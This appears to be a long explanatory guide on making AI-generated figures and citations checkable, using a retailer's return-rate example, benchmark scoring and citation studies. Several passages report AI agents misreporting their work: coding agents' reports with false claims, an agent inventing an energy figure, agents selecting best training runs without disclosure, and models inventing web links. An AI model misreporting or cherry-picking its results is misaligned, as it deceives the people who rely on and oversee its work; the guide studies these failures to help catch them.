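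Dates matter more because the retailer gives customers 30 days to return items, so an order from late September may come back in October. The 3,200 orders were placed during the quarter and had a return by 14 November. The warehouse had accepted returns from only 2,600 of them by 30 September. During the quarter it also accepted returns from 900 older orders, many from a June sale.

| What the numerator counts | Calculation | Return rate |
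|---|---|---|
| Orders placed in the quarter, with a return by 30 September | 2,600 ÷ 39,000 | 6.7% |
| Orders placed in the quarter, with a return by 14 November | 3,200 ÷ 39,000 | 8.2% |
| Orders with a return booked in the quarter, whenever placed | 3,500 ÷ 39,000 | 9.0% |

The 6.7% understates how often customers return things, because many still had time to do so. The 9.0% is available as soon as the quarter ends and reflects the warehouse's workload, but it divides returns that include June's orders by a total that excludes those orders. If sales halved after a busy quarter, this rate would jump even if customers were no more likely to return anything. The 8.2% uses the same set of orders for both the returns and the total, but nobody can calculate it until November.

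The retailer's glossary dates each return by the day the warehouse accepts it. That rule determines how many returns fall in the quarter, but not which orders count toward the return rate, so "return rate" needs its own entry.

### The fields of a label

Each field exposes a different kind of mistake.

| Field | Error that it exposes |
|---|---|
| Name | A reader takes the order rate for the unit rate. |
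| Formula | The assistant averaged three monthly rates instead of dividing the quarter's totals. |
| Numerator | The query counted returned units, not orders. Dividing 5,000 units by 40,000 orders gives 12.5%, which is not a rate of anything. |
| Denominator | The query counted only orders that the retailer had already delivered. |
| Filters | Test orders are still in the data, or the figure covers one region. |
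| Period | The query used the date of the return when the reader expected the date of the order, or it missed the last day of the quarter. |
| Unit | A reader mistakes euros for thousands of euros, or a change in percentage points for a change in per cent. |
| Data snapshot | Two people get different results because more returns arrived in between. |
| Definition version | One figure includes exchanges and the other does not. |
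| Query run | The figure came from a different query, such as an earlier attempt. |
| Rounding and uncertainty | A reader treats a rounding difference as a change, or an estimate from a sample as a full count. |

A complete label for the retailer's figure might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Return rate by orders: **8.2%** |
| Formula | Orders with at least one return ÷ orders placed × 100 |
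| Numerator | 3,200 orders with a return accepted by 14 November 2026 |
| Denominator | 39,000 orders |
| Filters | Test orders excluded (1,000); all regions; online and shops |
| Period | Orders placed from 1 July to 30 September 2026, both days included |
| Unit | Per cent of orders |
| Data snapshot | Sales database at the close of 14 November 2026 |
| Definition version | "Return", version 3; "return rate", version 1 |
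| Query run | 20417, on 16 November 2026 at 09:12 |
| Rounding and uncertainty | Rounded from 8.205%. Full count, so no sampling error. Later returns not included. |

The run number leads to the query itself:

```
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT o.order_id) AS orders,
       COUNT(DISTINCT r.order_id) AS orders_with_return
FROM orders AS o
LEFT JOIN returns_v3 AS r
       ON r.order_id = o.order_id
      AND r.accepted_on <= '2026-11-14'
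WHERE o.placed_on BETWEEN '2026-07-01' AND '2026-09-30'
  AND o.is_test = FALSE;
```

The table `returns_v3` contains the items that meet version 3 of the definition. An analyst can recompute the rate without running the query.

1. Open the snapshot of 14 November and count the orders placed in the period. There are 40,000.
2. Remove the test orders, which leaves 39,000.
3. Count how many of those have at least one accepted return. There are 3,200.
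4. Divide 3,200 by 39,000 to get 0.08205, and round to 8.2%.

If the analyst's count differs at one of these steps, that is where to look for the mistake. The percentage alone is a weaker check, because with 39,000 orders any numerator from 3,179 to 3,217 gives 8.2% after rounding. The manager, who has no access to the database, can still do the division and compare the 39,000 with the order count in the monthly sales report.

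Recomputing works well when someone has kept the inputs. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) re-ran AI agents' simulations after rebuilding each input file as it was at the time. In 4,971 of 5,009 cases the new report was identical to the stored one, and the other 38 differed only in the order of their lines. A sales database changes every day, so the retailer has to keep the snapshot to get the same reliability.

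### Building the label from the query that ran

Suppose the assistant answers "8.0%, excluding test orders", but its query doesn't remove them. If the model also writes the label, it will probably repeat the mistake. If software builds the label from the query, the label shows a denominator of 40,000 and has no entry for test orders in its filters field, so a reader can see that the sentence is wrong.

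*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) distinguishes the plan and report that an AI agent writes from the log of the actions it executed. An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps using software tools. A model's description of its query belongs with the report, because it is also text that the model wrote.

Xu and colleagues found that the description of a single short query nearly always agrees with the query itself. Agreement seems to be much worse for longer work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports by programming agents against the records of what the agents had done, and found that 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. In one case from the same collection of conversations, an agent assured a developer that its change would create some missing database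 tables, but the code discarded every instruction for creating them because each one began with a comment. Many of the false claims in the study were about whether the work had succeeded, so this is indirect evidence about calculated figures.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) gives more direct evidence from an agent that ran an experiment and wrote it up. The agent removed half the connections in a small neural network and reported that the network now used about 596 picojoules of energy. Its results file listed 1,191.4, the same as before the change. No code had produced the 596 figure; the agent had halved the original while writing, assuming that the hardware would skip the missing connections.

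Invented figures like this may be less common than real figures used in the wrong place. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, traced numbers in papers by AI research agents back to the agents' files. Of the 53 numbers they found without proper support, 47 were in the files but belonged to another experiment, metric or run. One paper gave 1.57 as a method's overhead, when the matching entry was a timing of 1.57 seconds. Others presented a single run as an average over several. Checking only that a number appears somewhere in the files is almost useless, since 87 to 95% of the unsupported numbers in their data passed such a check. At the retailer, 8.0% might well appear in the results as the rate for one region in June.

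Alfaqeeh and colleagues built software that compares the words around a number with the labels in the result files. When it certified a number, human annotators agreed in 78 of 85 cases, but it certified only about a quarter of the numbers, and most of the rest were traceable too. Attaching the source when the query runs is much easier than matching numbers to their sources afterwards, and the retailer could do it as follows.

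1. The software runs the query and stores the result under a run number.
2. It copies the counts from the result, and the dates and filters from the text of the query.
3. It takes the snapshot time from the database and the version from the glossary.
4. It divides, rounds and places the percentage in the answer. The model writes the sentence around the figure but never types the figure.

If a semantic layer writes the query, the filters and dates are already in separate fields. If a model writes the SQL itself, software may have trouble putting a complicated condition into plain words, in which case it can print the condition as written. The model can add a translation, as long as the label marks it as the model's.

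A label built this way serves its purpose by describing the query accurately, even when the query is wrong, but it cannot expose errors in the data. If the web team forgot to mark 300 test orders as tests, the filter will run correctly and still leave those orders in the denominator.

A label also doesn't show which other figures the assistant calculated and left out. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports almost 5,000 runs across three datasets. The AI analysts given each dataset had the same hypothesis to test and the same quantity to estimate. Even among runs that passed an audit, they reached opposite conclusions because they chose different control variables, statistical methods and ways of combining years. Prompts that encouraged an analyst to look for support raised the share of supportive results by 34 to 66 percentage points, compared with a prompt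 that called the hypothesis implausible. Any of those results could be perfectly labelled. Recording how many queries the assistant ran for the same question, with a link to each, would help a reader see whether 8.2% was the only answer or was picked from several because it was convenient.

### How people check AI-made figures

*How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2023) is the early study in this area, and appeared at CHI 2024, a conference on human–computer interaction. The researchers watched 22 people at a large software company check analyses by OpenAI's Code Interpreter, most of which contained a mistake. The participants could see the AI's explanation, its code, the original data and the tables it had made along the way. In 41 of 52 checks, they began with the procedure the AI had followed. Once something looked wrong, they often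 turned to the data to see whether the result made sense.

In one task, the AI had to answer "How many items purchased within the month of November were returned to seller?" The company wanted the number of different products, but the AI added up the units. One analyst used the AI's explanation and code to work out what result to expect, saw that the result matched, and accepted it. This checked the answer against the AI's own reasoning. A label that gave the unit as "units, not distinct products" would have given the analyst something to compare with the question.

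Participants in a study by Gu and colleagues often noticed errors faster when the AI stated its assumptions, for instance that a column called "2021" held each hotel's ranking in that year. The researchers did not vary this systematically, so this evidence is only suggestive. Some participants also distrusted tables and charts because they could not tell whether the AI or ordinary software had made them, which is a reason to mark a label as software-generated.

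Newer studies are less encouraging. Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, gave 12 database questions to 20 people who knew SQL. Half wrote their own queries, and half used an assistant that ran on GPT-4o. The assistant's users took 31% less time per question but got 46% right, against 64% for the others. With so few people, the difference in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Of the assistant group's 65 wrong answers, 34 came from queries that ran normally and returned something plausible. When asked how many authors were named Adam, four of the ten assistant users searched for "Adam" anywhere in the name and got 39 instead of 21, because the search also found Douglas Adams. All four could see the query. A filter that reads "name contains 'Adam'" is easier to understand than SQL, but users still have to read it to notice the error.

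People who do not read code have a harder time. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) showed marketing and sales staff plain-language accounts of AI analyses. They warned the staff that the AI often made mistakes and offered a bonus to those who found the most, but participants still missed serious flaws, including some that took no technical knowledge to spot. One account judged a sales forecast by a mean squared error of about 133,936,095, which is in squared units of sales and which hardly anyone could interpret. Its square root, about 11,573, is at least in the same unit as the sales.

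In another task, the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tried only $1,000. When the account was an ordinary paragraph, 5 of 10 people noticed. When Virk and Liu set it out in steps, 8 of 9 did, but only 4 of 9 did when each step also included technical alternatives. The groups were far too small to settle much, though the result fits the idea that a label should be short. The retailer could put one line under the figure, "3,200 of 39,000 orders placed July–September, returned by 14 November, tests excluded", and show the full label when a reader clicks. None of these studies tested such a label.

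### Metrics for investors, and changes of method

Listed companies have faced the same problem with the figures they choose to publish. In guidance that the Federal Register (2020) published that February, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, set out what should accompany a performance metric in management's discussion of its results. Its examples include sales per square foot, monthly active users, staff turnover and the number of data breaches. The SEC generally expects a company to give:

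- a clear definition of the metric and how the company calculates it;
- the reasons why it is useful to investors;
- how management uses it to run or monitor the business.

The company should also consider whether the metric would mislead readers unless it discloses the underlying estimates or assumptions. If the company changes the method, it should consider disclosing the change, the reasons for it, its effect on current and earlier figures, and anything else readers need to understand the results. If the change is large enough, the company may need to recalculate the earlier figures.

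For example, suppose the retailer counted test orders until the end of June and published a return rate of 8.1% for the second quarter, from 3,240 of 40,000 orders. It then excludes them and publishes 8.2% for the third quarter, so the rate seems to have risen. But without its 1,500 test orders, the second quarter's rate was 3,240 ÷ 38,500, or 8.4%, so the rate actually fell. A change note on the label could read: "Test orders excluded from the third quarter of 2026 because they are not sales. This raises the third-quarter rate from 8.0% to 8.2%. Second quarter recalculated from 8.1% to 8.4%."

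The SEC's standard calls for an explanation of why a metric is useful, which a calculation label does not include. The retailer could put that explanation in its glossary entry for the return rate. But the standard is guidance about material information, leaves room for judgment, and does not call for the numerator, the snapshot or the query. An investor can learn from such a disclosure what a metric means, but usually cannot recompute it.

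### Labelling AI test scores

An AI system's test score is also a calculated figure, and buyers often see it without a label. If a system has a 50% chance of solving each task on each independent attempt, its score depends on how the tester counts attempts.

| What the score counts | Score |
|---|---|
| One attempt at each task | 50% |
| A task counts if any of five attempts succeeds | 96.9% |
| A task counts only if all five attempts succeed | 3.1% |
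| The best of five complete runs through 100 tasks | about 56% |

The second figure is 1 − 0.5⁵, since the system fails a task only if it fails all five attempts. People might reasonably call both this figure and the one in the last row "best of five", although this one is 41 points higher.

Real attempts are rarely independent in this way, because some tasks are hard for a system every time. If a system always solved half the tasks and never solved the rest, it would score 50% with one attempt or with five. If it had a 90% chance on half the tasks and a 10% chance on the rest, it would still score 50% with one attempt, but about 70% if a task counted as solved when any of five attempts succeeded. A tester therefore cannot convert a one-attempt score into a five-attempt score, or the reverse, and has to report which was measured.

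A score from five attempts is also useful only if somebody can pick out the right answer. A programmer may have automatic tests for that, but the retailer's manager has no such way to choose among five different return rates, so she should look at the score for one attempt. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a 2026 case study, InnovationEval, in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best one for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, and most of the claimed improvement disappeared when the researcher removed the selection that the rules did not allow.

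Besides the number of attempts, the label should name the exact model and the *harness*, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools and collects its answers. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that one of the agents supplied with TAU-bench, a test of AI agents, had test questions among the worked examples in its instructions. Part of any score from that harness would have come from copying. The researchers found the problem by reading logs and removed that agent from their analysis.

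The label should also include the answer key and the grading method. *SpotIt* (2025) notes that a model's database query can differ from the official one because the model is wrong, the official query is wrong, or the question is ambiguous. Ipeirotis and Zheng checked their own key and found that one question had the wrong official answer. For the question about authors named Adam, the hint to participants and the official query disagreed over a hyphenated first name. Grading by the hint instead would have raised the score of the people who wrote their own queries from 64.2% to 68.3%. Their treatment of failures also affected the scores. One participant's assistant timed out on 11 of 12 questions, and leaving that person out raised the assistant group's score from 46% to 50%.

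*Measure*, part of a playbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends documenting test sets, metrics and testing tools. It also suggests recording the metrics that an organisation considered but did not use, which makes it harder to pick the most flattering one afterwards. NIST plans to update the playbook after revising the underlying framework.

Finally, the label needs a margin of error, because a test uses only a sample of the tasks that people will give the system. For a score *p* on *n* independent tasks, the usual 95% margin is

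1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*).

For a score of 50% on 100 tasks, the formula gives a margin of 9.8 percentage points, or a range of roughly 40 to 60%. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks. The formula works badly for small samples and for scores near 0 or 100%. In one sample, Alfaqeeh and colleagues' software was right about 27 of 29 certified numbers, for which the formula would put the upper limit above 100%. They used an exact method instead, which gives a range of 77 to 99%. Neither method accounts for a faulty answer key or leaked questions.

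Two scores with overlapping margins can still differ reliably if both come from the same tasks. In Rumiantsau and Fokeev's test of written definitions, the ranges for Claude Opus 4.7 with and without the document overlap because each margin is more than nine points. But of the 27 questions whose result changed, 22 went from wrong to right. If the document made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least that uneven would happen about 0.15% of the time. Anyone comparing two systems should therefore ask for the result on each question as well as the two totals.

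The retailer's analysts can report the assistant's overall score of 98% with a margin of error of about 0.9 points. The 70% score for questions about returns comes from only 50 answers, so its margin is nearly 13 points.

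## Linking statements to sources that readers can check

A calculation label suits a figure from a database, but many answers rely on documents such as contracts, policies, research papers and web pages. Suppose the retailer's manager asks the assistant how long a competitor called Northgate gives customers to return clothes. The assistant searches the web and replies, "Northgate gives customers 60 days and charges €3 for collection", followed by a link. To check this, the manager has to read Northgate's own returns terms rather than redo a calculation, so the link is useful only if it leads to those terms.

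### How systems attach citations

Most assistants that search the web add citations as they write. Software runs the search, numbers the passages it finds and gives them to the model, which puts a passage number after each sentence it writes. If the software then turns the numbers into links, every link leads to a page the search returned. If the model writes the web address itself, it may produce a plausible address that never existed. Neither method ensures that the page supports the sentence.

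Other systems write first, then search for a page that supports each statement, and attach the page or edit the statement to fit. This can add sources to text from a model that never searched. But the model did not get the statement from that page, so the answer may become verifiable without becoming traceable. The search may also overlook pages that disagree. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, mention a comparison of the two approaches that found a consistent trade-off between coverage and correctness.

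Some interfaces return the exact passage cited. Anthropic's Citations API, for example, gives the position of the cited text in the source document, down to the character. Developers can get a similar result by telling a model to quote the source and using software to search the source for the quotation. Both methods can guarantee that the quoted words are in the document, but not that they support the statement.

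Models can attach genuine quotations to far more of their claims than those quotations fully support. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 222 clinical questions, along with sections from four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and required a word-for-word quotation for every claim. Eleven of the models attached a genuine quotation to more than 90% of their claims, but the share of claims that the quotations fully supported ranged from 13 to 78%. Claude Opus 5 attached genuine quotations to 98.0% of its claims, and the quotations fully supported 37.1% of its claims.

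Most of the other quotations supported part of the claim. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85.1%. So the guidelines supported most of what the model wrote, but it had quoted too little of them. A clinician who sees only the quotation can't tell whether the guideline supports the rest of the claim or the model made it up.

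### Four tests, in order

A reader can test any citation in four steps:

1. The link opens.
2. The page is on the subject.
3. A passage on the page supports the statement.
4. The source deserves belief.

Following this order saves work, because each test usually takes more effort than the one before and a failure makes the later ones pointless. Software can check whether the link works. A reader can see at a glance whether the source is about the right subject, but has to read carefully to tell whether it supports the statement, and may need knowledge of the field to judge the source.

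Suppose Northgate's page opens and is about returns, but it gives loyalty-card members 60 days and everyone else 30, and doesn't mention a collection charge. The citation passes two tests but fails the third, because the page doesn't support the statement. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from mathematics. A report calls the Taylor series a finite sum and cites a calculus textbook that covers Taylor series but defines them as infinite sums.

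A link can be broken because its page is gone or because the page never existed. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links from ten models and research agents and found that 5 to 18% did not open. They then looked for each dead link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Between 3 and 13% of all the links had no record there and had probably never existed. The other dead links had once led to real pages, and archived copies of those pages may still support the statements that cite them.

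With four OpenAI models, none of the dead links was in the archive, which suggests that the models invented the addresses rather than copying them from search results. OpenAI's deep research agent had more dead links (10.1%), but about two thirds of them had once worked. Rao and colleagues call their estimates of invented links lower bounds, which seems too confident because a real page that the archive never saved would count as invented.

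Broken links are fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a link checker to use on their own answers, the share of links that did not open fell from 4.9–16.0% to under 1%. The checker could not classify a further 10 to 20%, mostly because websites blocked it or the pages were behind paywalls. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, ran the checker but kept proposing links that the checker had flagged.

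AI models can also invent references to papers. In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026), GPT-5.5 was given a set of scientific papers and asked for 20 relevant references for each. More of the references were verifiable when the model used more reasoning effort.

### Citation recall and precision

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines the measures usually used for a whole answer. *Citation recall* is the share of statements that are fully supported by their citations. It counts every statement about the outside world, even an obvious one such as "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support the statement they follow.

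Partial support needs a rule. Suppose an answer says that cycling improves heart health and lowers cholesterol, with one page that covers only the heart and another that covers only cholesterol. Neither supports the whole statement, but together they do, so both count as correct. If the second page were missing, the first would not count. In general, if *F* citations fully support their statements, *P* give partial support that others complete (where no single citation is enough), and *N* is the total,

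precision = (*F* + *P*) ÷ *N*.

Suppose the assistant writes a report on competitors' returns policies with 20 statements and 25 citations.

| Citations | Number |
|---|---|
| Fully support their statement | 16 |
| Each support half of one statement, and together all of it | 2 |
| Support part of a statement, with nothing to support the rest | 4 |
| Support nothing in their statement | 3 |

If 12 of the 20 statements have full support, recall is 12 ÷ 20, or 60%. Precision is (16 + 2) ÷ 25, or 72%. Liu and colleagues also combine the two in a harmonic mean, called citation F1:

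2 × 0.72 × 0.60 ÷ (0.72 + 0.60) = 65%.

Deleting the seven bad citations would raise precision to 100% but leave recall at 60%, because the same eight statements would still lack support. Deleting those eight statements as well would raise recall to 100%. A system can therefore get a perfect score by writing only what it can copy from a page, whether or not that answers the question.

Liu and colleagues tested four search assistants in early 2023. Bing Chat had the highest precision, 89.5%, but the lowest ratings for usefulness. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied accurate sentences about biological evolution. Across the four systems, higher precision was strongly associated with lower perceived usefulness (a correlation of −0.96), although four systems are very few for a correlation.

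On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence. The share of fully supported sentences varied most, from 11.1% for YouChat to 68.7% for Perplexity. Liu and colleagues stress that verifiability is not the same as factuality. A statement fully supported by Northgate's own page can be false if the page is out of date, and an uncited statement can be true.

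### Tests of research agents

Since then, companies have built *deep research* agents, which run many searches and write long reports with citations. For *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put 303 questions to nine search assistants and research agents in August 2025. They recorded which sources each statement in an answer cited, and had a model judge which of the answer's listed sources supported it. Citation accuracy is the share of citations that the model judged to support their statements. A statement counts as unsupported if the model found no support for it in any listed source, whether or not the statement cited one.

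| System | Citation accuracy | Relevant statements without support |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| YouChat, deep research | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini, deep research | 50.3% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5, web search | 31.4% | 58.9% |

Perplexity's reports had about 30 statements each, but only about one citation for every five statements. Citation accuracy measures only the citations a report includes, so a buyer who asks for that figure alone learns nothing about the uncited statements.

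Some of these figures look doubtful. The paper's text gives Gemini's accuracy as 40.3%, not 50.3%, and GPT-5's deep research mode scored exactly 87.5% on three different measures. The judge's decisions correlated only 0.62 with those of human annotators on 100 examples. The large differences between systems are probably real, but differences of a few points may not be.

In a May 2026 paper, Onweller and colleagues applied the first three tests separately. They gave 14 models 130 research questions, opened every cited page, and had a model judge whether each page was on the right subject and whether it supported the statement that cited it. These are some of the results.

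| Model | Link opens | Page on the subject | Page supports the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

For all the frontier models, the links nearly always opened and the pages were mostly on the subject, but the share of sources that supported the statement ranged from 39 to 77% across models. Someone who clicks on GPT-5.4's links and skims the pages will almost always find what looks like a suitable source, but by this test, the source does not support the statement more than half the time.

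More searching reduced support for the models' statements. Onweller and colleagues let two models make between 2 and 150 tool calls, mostly searches and page visits. Support fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4's statements and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6's. The paper reports an average fall of about 42%, but that figure is in percentage points (62 for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Opus 4.6). Relative to their starting levels, GPT-5.4 lost 79% and Opus 4.6 lost 28%, so the average describes neither model well. The scores for links and subjects stayed above 92% throughout.

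Two scoring rules probably made the results look worse. The judge gave zero whenever it was uncertain whether a page supported a statement. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to all the uncited sentences before it. If a model writes four sentences and the link is for only the last, the other three may count as failures. Deeper searches may also lead to longer passages with one link at the end. That would explain part of the fall, but the experiment can't separate this from worse use of sources.

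Results for newer models suggest that the problem remains, although the tests differ too much to show a trend. On scientific questions, *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) scored GPT-5.5 Thinking at 0.417 for citation faithfulness and Claude Opus 4.7 Thinking at 0.528. CRAG+CiteFix, a system built for grounded answers, did better on attribution but gave less relevant answers. Zhang and colleagues' result for Opus 5 is more recent, but their stricter test required the quotation alone to support the claim.

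### Why other tests report 78 to 94%

Vendors can point to much higher scores in *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025), where 13 of the 16 systems tested had a citation accuracy of between 78 and 94%. The other three, all Perplexity models, scored lower, two of them below 50%. Harder questions are unlikely to explain the lower scores that Onweller and colleagues found, because they took some of their questions from the same benchmark.

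Different scoring rules probably explain much of the gap between the two studies' results. Du and colleagues had a model extract the statements that had a link, merged those that drew the same fact from the same page, and checked whether each page gave enough evidence. Statements without a link therefore could not lower the score. The studies also tested different models, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the rules.

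The imaginary report on returns policies shows how much rules can matter.

| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Share of statements with full support | 12 ÷ 20 = 60% |
| Share of citations that support the whole statement alone | 16 ÷ 25 = 64% |
| Precision as Liu and colleagues define it | 18 ÷ 25 = 72% |
| Share of citations that support at least part of the statement | 22 ÷ 25 = 88% |

*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains research agents, uses the last rule. Its judge accepts a citation if the source supports some key points of the statement. The Northgate citation might well pass under that rule, because the page does mention 60 days.

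Citation scores also depend on the judge. Leung and colleagues had six models decide whether pages supported statements, and a person settled the 115 cases in which the models disagreed. Each model matched the person's decision in only 43 to 67% of those cases. Selecting for disagreement picked out hard cases, but a report with many borderline citations could get quite different scores from two reasonable judges.

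Anyone comparing published citation scores should find out whether uncited statements count, whether partial support counts, how much text one citation covers, and what happens to uncertain cases.

### Where support gets lost

A deep research system often consists of several agents. One reads pages, another writes notes and an *orchestrator* assembles the report, so a fact may be rewritten several times before it reaches the reader. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced errors through three open-source systems by comparing what each agent wrote with what it had received. They looked for four faults: claims the input did not support, reliance on uncited input, missing citations, and citations that covered only part of what the agent had used.

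Agents that summarised one document at a time did best, with faults in 0.9 to 14.9% of sampled sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the fault rate was 62.0% for summaries of several documents at once and 70.8% for the agent that wrote notes. But most faults in AI-Q's final reports (84.7%) began with the orchestrator. About 31% of the orchestrator's faults were unsupported claims, and the rest were citation mistakes. The orchestrator often had a supported fact in its input but lost the link to the source while writing.

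Hirsch and colleagues then told the orchestrator to avoid uncited information and gave it raw extracts from the sources instead of the notes. Citation recall rose by 5% and the reports were no worse. The gain is modest, but it supports keeping the original passage attached to a fact for as long as possible.

Errors can also start before an agent writes anything. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, describe agents that rely on the short extracts in search results and never open the page. An extract that reads "return within 60 days" could leave out that the rule applies only to members. They also describe agents that fill gaps from memory when a report's structure requires information the sources do not contain. If the manager asks for a table of competitors' collection charges and the sources do not give Northgate's,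 the agent may guess it.

### Pages written by AI

The fourth test has become harder because AI systems now write many of the pages that other AI systems cite. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked four search assistants 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. They could extract text from 19,154 of the 26,266 pages that the assistants cited. Pangram, a tool that detects AI-generated text, classified about 16% of those 19,154 pages as AI-generated or likely to be.

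The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. Allaham and Diakopoulos describe these as shares of all the pages each assistant cited. That would include pages they could not read, so the shares among readable pages may be higher.

They treat their estimate as a lower bound. The detector, Pangram, did not mislabel any of 200 human-written texts, but it missed about 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated material. The 31% figure is right only if AI wrote all 105 articles, which nobody has confirmed. The estimate also depends on a single detector, and another might flag different pages.

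An AI-written page can be right. Northgate may have used a model to draft an accurate returns page, and that page would still be the best source on Northgate's rules. The risk is greater with a shopping site whose software rewrites other sites' articles. Five such pages may all say 60 days because they copied the same old article, in which case citing all five adds no more support than O'Neill's extra copies of the same newspaper. To judge a source, a reader needs to know who first made the claim and how they could know it, which an AI detector cannot show.

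### Better tracing without better answers

Improving citations does not necessarily improve the answers. Lunyakin (2026) tested this in *Auditable by Construction* using FinanceBench, a set of questions about companies' financial reports. The proposed system stores evidence in a graph that connects each company to its filings, each filing to its pages and each page to the evidence on it. It also records the path it took to each piece of evidence. Lunyakin compared it with BM25, a standard keyword search method, on 145 questions, using the same language model to write the answers.

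| | Graph | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability F1 | 0.515 | 0.463 |
| Correct answers | 11.0% | 11.7% |
| Evidence from the wrong company | 0% | 16.8% |

Traceability F1 combines precision and recall to measure how closely the evidence an answer cites matches the evidence it should have cited. The graph's lead of 0.052 is unlikely to be chance (95% interval 0.024 to 0.083). But the graph method got 16 questions right and the comparison method got 17, which is effectively no difference. Finding evidence did help in general, since the model got only 4.1% of questions right without any.

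A system can cite the right page and still give a wrong answer. Suppose a user asks for a company's profit margin, meaning net profit, and the model cites the correct income statement but divides gross profit by revenue. An accountant who opens the page can find the mistake quickly. That may be reason enough to pay for better tracing, but it doesn't justify checking fewer answers.

The low scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do with financial reports. Lunyakin used a small 8-billion-parameter model and a strict scoring rule that required an exact or numerically equal answer. In a more lenient review of 30 questions, the systems that retrieved evidence got 23 to 30% correct. The task was easier than real work in one way, because the systems searched only 189 preselected pieces of evidence rather than whole filings. Ordinary word matching had the largest weight in the graph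 system's final choice of evidence, so similar answers are not surprising.

### Writing a usable citation

The assistant's sentence about Northgate makes two claims and has one link to a whole page. It could look like this instead:

> Northgate gives loyalty-card members 60 days to return online orders.
> *Source:* Northgate, "Returns": "Members may return online orders within 60 days of delivery. All other customers have 30 days." Page updated 3 September 2026; read 16 November 2026.
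>
> Northgate charges €3 for collection.
> *No supporting source found.*

**A citation should quote the exact passage.** The quotation should be long enough to support every part of the statement, including any conditions. If the quotation had stopped after the first sentence, the manager would not have learned that other customers get 30 days. Software should copy the passage from the page or confirm that it appears there word for word, and the link should open the page at that passage.

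A citation is more useful if it includes the date the publisher last changed the page, if the page gives it, and the date the system read it. If Northgate shortens the period in December, the manager can then see that the answer came before the change. A stored copy would let her confirm what the page said when the system read it.

Each claim should have its own link. If a single link follows "60 days and charges €3 for collection", a reader who finds the 60 days on the linked page may assume that the page also covers the charge. Splitting the sentence also makes automatic checks more reliable, because the software no longer has to infer how much text a citation covers. If a claim needs two sources, the citation should show which part each one supports.

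**An AI answer should mark statements that have no support.** Software can easily flag a sentence with no citation. Flagging one whose citation doesn't support it is harder because it takes a judge, and the judges in these studies made many mistakes on close cases. The mark should distinguish "no source found" from "source found, support not checked". A claim with no source may still be true, and the marks need testing with real users to see how they respond. But with the marks, the manager knows which half of the answer she can repeat in a meeting, and that she should ask Northgate about the €3.

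## Recording how each output was produced

A calculation label explains a figure, and a citation shows where a statement comes from, but neither explains why the assistant gave that answer. Suppose the retailer's assistant gives the manager a return rate of 8.2% in November, then gives a director 9.4% for the same quarter in December. The two labels show that the December query left out orders placed in shops, but not why it did. The vendor may have replaced the model, someone may have edited the assistant's instructions, or the director may have asked about online orders a minute earlier in the same conversation. The retailer can find out only if it kept a record of both runs.

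### The record of one answer

The record should let a stranger work out how an answer was produced without asking anyone who was there. The record for the manager's answer on 16 November might look like this:

| Time | What the record holds |
|---|---|
| 09:12:03 | *Request:* "What was our return rate last quarter?" First message in the conversation. The manager may see all regions. |
| 09:12:04 | *Model and settings:* the vendor's dated model version; temperature 0; answer limited to 2,000 tokens |
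| 09:12:04 | *Instructions:* prompt version 14, with the full text as the model received it |
| 09:12:04 | *Retrieved documents:* glossary entries "return", version 3, and "return rate", version 1 |
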